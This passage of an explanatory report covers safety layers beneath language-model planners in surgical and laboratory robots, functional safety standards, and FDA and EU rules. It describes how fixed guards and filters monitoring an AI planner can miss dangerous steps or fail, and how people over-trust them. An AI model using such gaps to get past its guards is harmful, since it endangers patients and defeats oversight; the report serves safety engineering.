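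| Needle partway through tissue | Stop pushing, but let the arm yield gently | Breathing moves the tissue, and a rigid needle could tear it |
| Cutting with electric current | Switch off the current, then hold still | The current can go on burning tissue after the tool stops |
| Holding a bleeding vessel | Keep the grip, stop the arm and call the surgeon | Opening the jaws restarts the bleeding |

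The layer then needs the correct phase, because a wrong one could trigger the wrong response. Automatic recognition is not yet reliable enough, since the vision network in the rabbit operations agreed with the surgeon only about a quarter of the time. Fixed code can directly measure some of the relevant conditions. For example, if the jaws are closed and under load, the layer can keep them closed whatever phase the planner reports. A spring or mechanical lock could hold them closed through a power failure, with a manual release for the surgeon.

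Published systems have barely tested whether stopping is safe in the middle of a procedure. Park and colleagues' filter triggers an emergency stop whenever it finds no permitted motion. MedVLA, RoboAssist and the rabbit appendectomy robot also stop after most failed checks, but none of their reported trials includes a stop while the robot is gripping a bleeding vessel.

### Layers that conflict

Two sensible rules can leave a robot with nothing it may do. Suppose the vial robot has these three:

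- It must disinfect before it enters the isolation room.
- The disinfection unit will not run while the robot is holding a drug.
- The robot may put a drug down only at its destination.

If the vial is going to the isolation room and the robot collects it before disinfecting, the robot gets stuck. It must disinfect before it enters the room, but it cannot disinfect while holding the vial, and it cannot put the vial down until it is in the room.

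Software can find a deadlock like this before the robot runs by checking that every combination of conditions has a way out. Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, so designers of larger systems have to check parts separately or accept that some deadlocks will appear in use. To handle those deadlocks, they need a time limit, a fixed order of priority between the rules, and a report that names the rules in conflict. The order should be set for each phase of the task, because either "release if the force is too high" or "keep hold of the bleeding vessel" may need to come first.

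Conflicts can also arise between layers. Sinha and colleagues warn that differences in timing or in how two layers represent the world can cause unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone, though they do not measure this. For example, a planner might use an image to command a movement 5 mm to the left. If the filter moves the tool 4 mm to the right to avoid tissue while the planner is still processing the image, the movement will end 4 mm from the intended position. Attaching a time and a starting position to each command would let the lower layer reject one that is out of date.

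Simulations have shown some of what such a layer can miss. Tabbara and colleagues found that their filter sometimes pushed the arm out of the main camera's view, after which the filter lacked complete information about what it was protecting. In Park and colleagues' system, the filter corrects the gripper's path and a separate controller determines how the joints follow it. Both can work correctly while the elbow hits something. Park and colleagues suggest modelling that controller's behaviour or moving the filter to a lower level.

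### Trusting the guard too much

A guard can make people less careful. Suppose a planner makes 100 dangerous mistakes and the surgeon catches 90% of them, so 10 reach the patient. A guard that stops 80 of the mistakes leaves 20 for the surgeon. If she is as watchful as before, only 2 get through. In general, the share that gets through is

(1 − g)(1 − c)

where g is the share that the guard stops and c is the share of the rest that the surgeon catches. If her share falls from 90% to 50% because she relies on the guard, 10 mistakes reach the patient again and the guard has achieved nothing. Her task also becomes harder, because the mistakes that remain are the ones the guard cannot detect, such as a perfectly executed clip on the wrong duct.

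Whether guards beneath language models lead people to supervise less is still largely untested. Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners how confident they would be in deploying two kinds of safeguard. The revised rules scored 4.80 out of 5, and a language-model classifier scored 2.77. The practitioners valued the rules for being deterministic and easy to audit, which are good reasons to prefer them. But the study compared two guards and did not measure whether having one changes how much people supervise. A score of 4.80 is also rather high for rules that missed one unsafe run in nine on new tasks.

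The Therac-25 is a warning because its manufacturer's assurances that overdoses were impossible gave hospitals little reason to suspect one. A display could at least show the guard's limits by listing what the guard has checked, such as force, speed and position, and what it has not, such as which duct is in the jaws. Asking the surgeon to confirm everything would be a poor substitute. Sinha and colleagues caution that a robot that defers too often can overwhelm its operators.

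## What do standards and regulators require of the layer?

Telling users what a guard does not check is helpful, but safety engineers rank it low as a form of protection. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), lists three ways to reduce risk, in order of preference: designing out the hazard, such as by using an arm too weak to injure anyone; adding guards and protective devices; and giving users information. Functional safety, the discipline that deals with guards and protective devices, requires evidence that each one works reliably enough.

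### Putting a number on a safety function

Engineers begin by identifying hazards, such as a laboratory arm hitting someone who reaches across the bench. For each hazard, they define a safety function, such as cutting motor power when a hand breaks a light beam, and set a limit on how often it may fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the arm running when it should stop, while an unnecessary stop is only a nuisance. They must then show that the design meets the limit.

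IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849, a standard for machinery, has five performance levels (PLs). For functions in frequent or continuous use, they correspond as follows:

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | PL a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
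| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – |

One dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the limit that would take 30 million hours of testing to support, is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Engineers usually calculate such rates from the known failure rates of the parts. If a single circuit develops dangerous faults at a rate λ, and self-tests detect a share DC of them in time to stop the machine, the remaining rate is

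λ · (1 − DC)

A circuit with two dangerous faults per million hours, 90% of which are detected, has an undetected dangerous fault rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls within the range for SIL 2 and PL d. The standards also set requirements for the circuit's structure and development, so this rate alone does not qualify it for either level.

The calculation suits relays, which wear out at measurable rates. A software bug causes systematic failures, which recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design. For software, the standards therefore rely mostly on disciplined specification, coding and testing. This approach is hard to apply to a language model, because its behaviour comes from training data and no specification fully describes that behaviour.

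The planner can also affect how much harm gets past a fixed gate. Suppose the gate misses one dangerous step in 1,000. If the planner proposes one such step a year, the gate lets one through every thousand years on average. If the planner proposes ten a day, the gate lets through three or four a year.

### The rules for surgical robots

Safety integrity levels (SILs) and performance levels (PLs) apply mainly to industrial and laboratory machinery. IEC 61508 excludes medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series, although medical manufacturers can still use its methods. Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, estimating the probability and severity of each harm and deciding what risk is acceptable, so no single failure rate applies to every device.

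IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, requires a device to remain safe when any single fault occurs. It also requires the manufacturer to identify the device's essential performance, meaning the clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment, including the connections between the robot and its instruments. If a robot is holding a bleeding vessel closed, its grip could count as essential performance, so a control layer that cut the power at every fault might fail the standard. These requirements apply regardless of what kind of program chooses the robot's movements.

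IEC/TR 60601-4-1 gives separate guidance on autonomy. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, this guidance describes a system by how far it generates, selects, executes and monitors options. In a layered robot, the language model generates options and perhaps selects one, and the layers below execute and monitor the selected option.

### Keeping the language model out of Class C

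IEC 62304, whose current text is IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), governs how manufacturers develop and maintain the software in medical devices. Siemens summarises its three safety classes by the worst injury a failure could cause: none for Class A, a non-serious injury for Class B, and death or serious injury for Class C. To choose the class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail and considers the consequences.

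Protection outside the software can lower the software's safety class. Med Device Guide's *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software Lifecycle* gives the example of a motorised surgical tool whose software controls its speed. If an independent circuit limits the current so the motor can never run dangerously fast, the software might qualify for Class A or B. The circuit can't share a processor with the software it guards against.

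A software system takes the highest class of any of its components, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation. A surgical robot's software would therefore often be Class C. For Class C software, the manufacturer must document a detailed design for every software unit, which is hardly possible in any useful sense for a model's billions of learned weights. A model from an outside supplier would probably also count as "software of unknown provenance", a category for components that the manufacturer did not develop for the device. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) makes clear that a manufacturer cannot put the device's entire software system in that category.

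The system as a whole stays in Class C, but segregation allows a component to have a lower class if the manufacturer shows that its failures cannot spread to other components. The Johner Institute considers a separate processor and memory area usually sufficient. Lowering the class of the entire system requires independent hardware.

Suppose a planner runs on its own computer and can only send the names of skills, such as "hold", "retract" and "clip", to a Class C controller. To put the planner in Class A, the manufacturer would have to show at least that:

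1. The planner cannot alter the controller's memory, limits or stored rules.
2. Silence, a flood of messages or a power failure on the planner's computer cannot delay the controller.
3. The controller rejects every malformed or unknown command.
4. Every command that the controller accepts is safe in the situation where it accepts it.

Separate hardware and a strict message format can settle the first three. The fourth depends on the operation. A planner that chooses which duct to clip can cause a serious injury by choosing the wrong one, however well the computers are separated, so it would belong in Class C unless an independent check confirmed the duct. A planner that only chose camera views might qualify for a lower class if the controller kept the endoscope clear of tissue and a misleading view could not cause serious harm.

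The classes may change. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft would replace them with two levels of rigour, the lower roughly matching Class A and the higher covering B and C. Moving a planner from C to B might then save no work. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that a first committee draft had received nearly 1,500 comments and that a second was coming. The institute expects publication perhaps in 2029, so the 2015 text still applies. A German committee is discussing ways to restore some of the difference between B and C.

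### Supervising AI with conventional functions

TR 5469 notes that established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it. It fills part of the gap by sorting AI according to its role. The examples in this table apply its levels to the kinds of system covered so far:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that detects a person and stops the arm |
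| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network that reports a worn sensor |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system | A language model that drafts a gate's rules |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A planner that makes more or fewer dangerous requests |
| D | Outside it, with enough segregation and control to have no effect | A planner whose worst possible requests the layer can always handle |

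The report also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I, and additional methods can fill the gaps for Class II. No known methods sufficiently reduce the risk for Class III. Deep learning models usually fall into Class II or III. A large language model is probably in Class III, because nobody can yet demonstrate that it has the properties a safety function needs.

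The report gives no adequate method for using Class III technology at usage levels A to C, but at level D designers can use existing standards whatever the technology. A language-model planner therefore has a recognised route to approval only if its use counts as level D. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and most planners do this. To argue for level D, a designer could assume that the planner constantly makes dangerous requests and show that the layer is reliable enough even then. A gate that misses one dangerous step in 1,000 would probably fail that test.

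The report describes arrangements for supervising AI that are much like Simplex and the safety filter, which some engineers call a safety cage. If the cage's limits are too tight, the AI adds nothing, because the machine does what the limiter would have done by itself. For machines that respond to commands gradually, the report recommends barrier functions or similar methods over fixed limits. It also allows an AI monitor if the designers can justify its independence from the system it supervises.

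All this is advice, because a technical report contains no requirements. A three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain some. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, Part 1 sets requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional functions that keep an AI system safe. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 gives examples, and the comment period for a committee draft of it, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

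### A robot with an "ISO-compliant" architecture

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that slows or stops an industrial arm when a person comes too close. The system is intended to meet Performance Level d (PL d) and Category 3 of ISO 13849. Category 3 requires that no single fault disable the safety function.

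The language model works only at the design stage. It turns the text of ISO 13849 into a formula, which engineers then have to verify:

d ≥ v · T + 1.5 · b

The distance between person and robot must be at least their highest closing speed times the system's response time, plus one and a half times the robot's braking distance. While the robot is running, two identical low-cost computers each use a neural network to find people in camera images. Fixed code converts the people's positions into distances and determines whether the robot should run normally, slow down or stop. This rule is deterministic, but it depends on a learned detector. Under TR 5469, the language model is at level B and the detector is at level A1, which is more demanding.

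The formula shows why engineers need to verify what the language model produces. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves at 1 metre a second and takes 0.4 seconds to brake. The braking distance is 0.2 metres, and with a response time of 58 milliseconds the formula requires 0.45 metres of separation. But the formula leaves out the 0.64 metres the person walks while the robot is braking. The separation would need to be about 0.99 metres, and at 0.45 metres the two would collide while the robot was still moving. Huang and colleagues give the factor of 1.5 as an example and call the margin conservative, but it is too small if the person keeps walking.

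Over 10,000 test cycles, the system took an average of 35 to 40 milliseconds, and at most 58, to process an image and reach a decision. If a cycle takes too long, the software triggers an emergency stop. The researchers also caused four kinds of fault. The system detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds but took 2 seconds to detect a failed sensor, a delay the designers had chosen to avoid false alarms. A person can walk more than 3 metres in that time, so the other computer has to provide the protection then, and also during the 40 seconds or so that a computer takes to restart after a serious fault.

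The researchers did not report how often the detector misses a person, which matters at least as much as its speed. PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Two computers protect against a broken part, but if both run the same network, both may overlook the same worker crouching behind a box. TR 5469 therefore recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for example by using different training data or a different kind of sensor.

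The system's two more ambitious functions, recognising abnormal objects and abnormal behaviour, ran on a separate workstation. They averaged 0.68 and 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nobody has certified the design. Despite the paper's title, Huang and colleagues describe it as a practical path towards the standard and do not claim full certification.

### What the FDA has cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far cleared surgical robots with little autonomy. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened nearly 38,000 records and found 49 surgical robots with clearances between 2015 and 2023:

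| Level of autonomy | Robots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Robot assistance, under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 86% |
| 2: Task autonomy, with preprogrammed actions | 4 | 8% |
| 3: Conditional autonomy, with plans generated for each patient | 3 | 6% |
| 4 and 5: High and full autonomy | 0 | 0% |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. The surgeon still chooses which of the proposed actions the robot carries out, much as a nurse might approve the vial robot's plan. A robot's level depends partly on how the levels are defined. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article, puts robotic bone milling at level 4 because the robot removes the bone on its own once the surgeon has approved the plan.

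Only two of the 49 robots had machine learning features in their FDA records, and these helped with tasks such as aligning the robot with the patient, moving the camera and taking measurements. Three more were marketed as having AI features that their FDA summaries did not mention. The review reports no language model in any of the robots, though it ends in 2023. Since then, no clear example has emerged of a cleared device in which a language model chooses the movements. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to March 2026 and found no report of a robot trained by trial and error operating autonomously on a person. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies it covered reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation in line with regulations.

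All 49 robots were in the FDA's moderate-risk class, and 44 reached the market through its 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Only 19 had accompanying clinical data, including all three at level 3. Lee and colleagues warn that small changes can add up to a very different machine, even when each version is equivalent to the last. A robot that plans from spoken requests has no obvious predecessor, so its manufacturer might need the De Novo process for new kinds of device, or full premarket approval if the FDA considered the risk high.

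The FDA's advisers discussed generative AI in medical devices in November 2024. The agency's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI-enabled devices in general, and it invited comments on whether the guidance suits generative AI. Another FDA policy lets a manufacturer obtain advance authorisation for specified changes to an AI model. That would matter for a language-model planner, because a supplier may replace the model every few months. The policy covers only changes described in advance, so the manufacturer would need to control which version the robot uses.

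### European rules

The EU regulates surgical robots mainly as medical devices, but its device rules also apply the requirements for machinery where those are more specific. Under the new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, the control system of a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. A fixed layer beneath the planner is an obvious way to meet that requirement, although it is debatable whether a language model with frozen weights counts as self-evolving. The regulation also requires an outside assessment of self-evolving machine learning components that perform safety functions, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of the safety layer.

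The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record keeping and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act as adopted in 2024 put medical devices and machinery in the second group.

Under the 2024 text, AI in such a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. A safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people by failing. A planner that chooses which duct to clip could meet that definition even if the conventional code beneath it performs every safety function.
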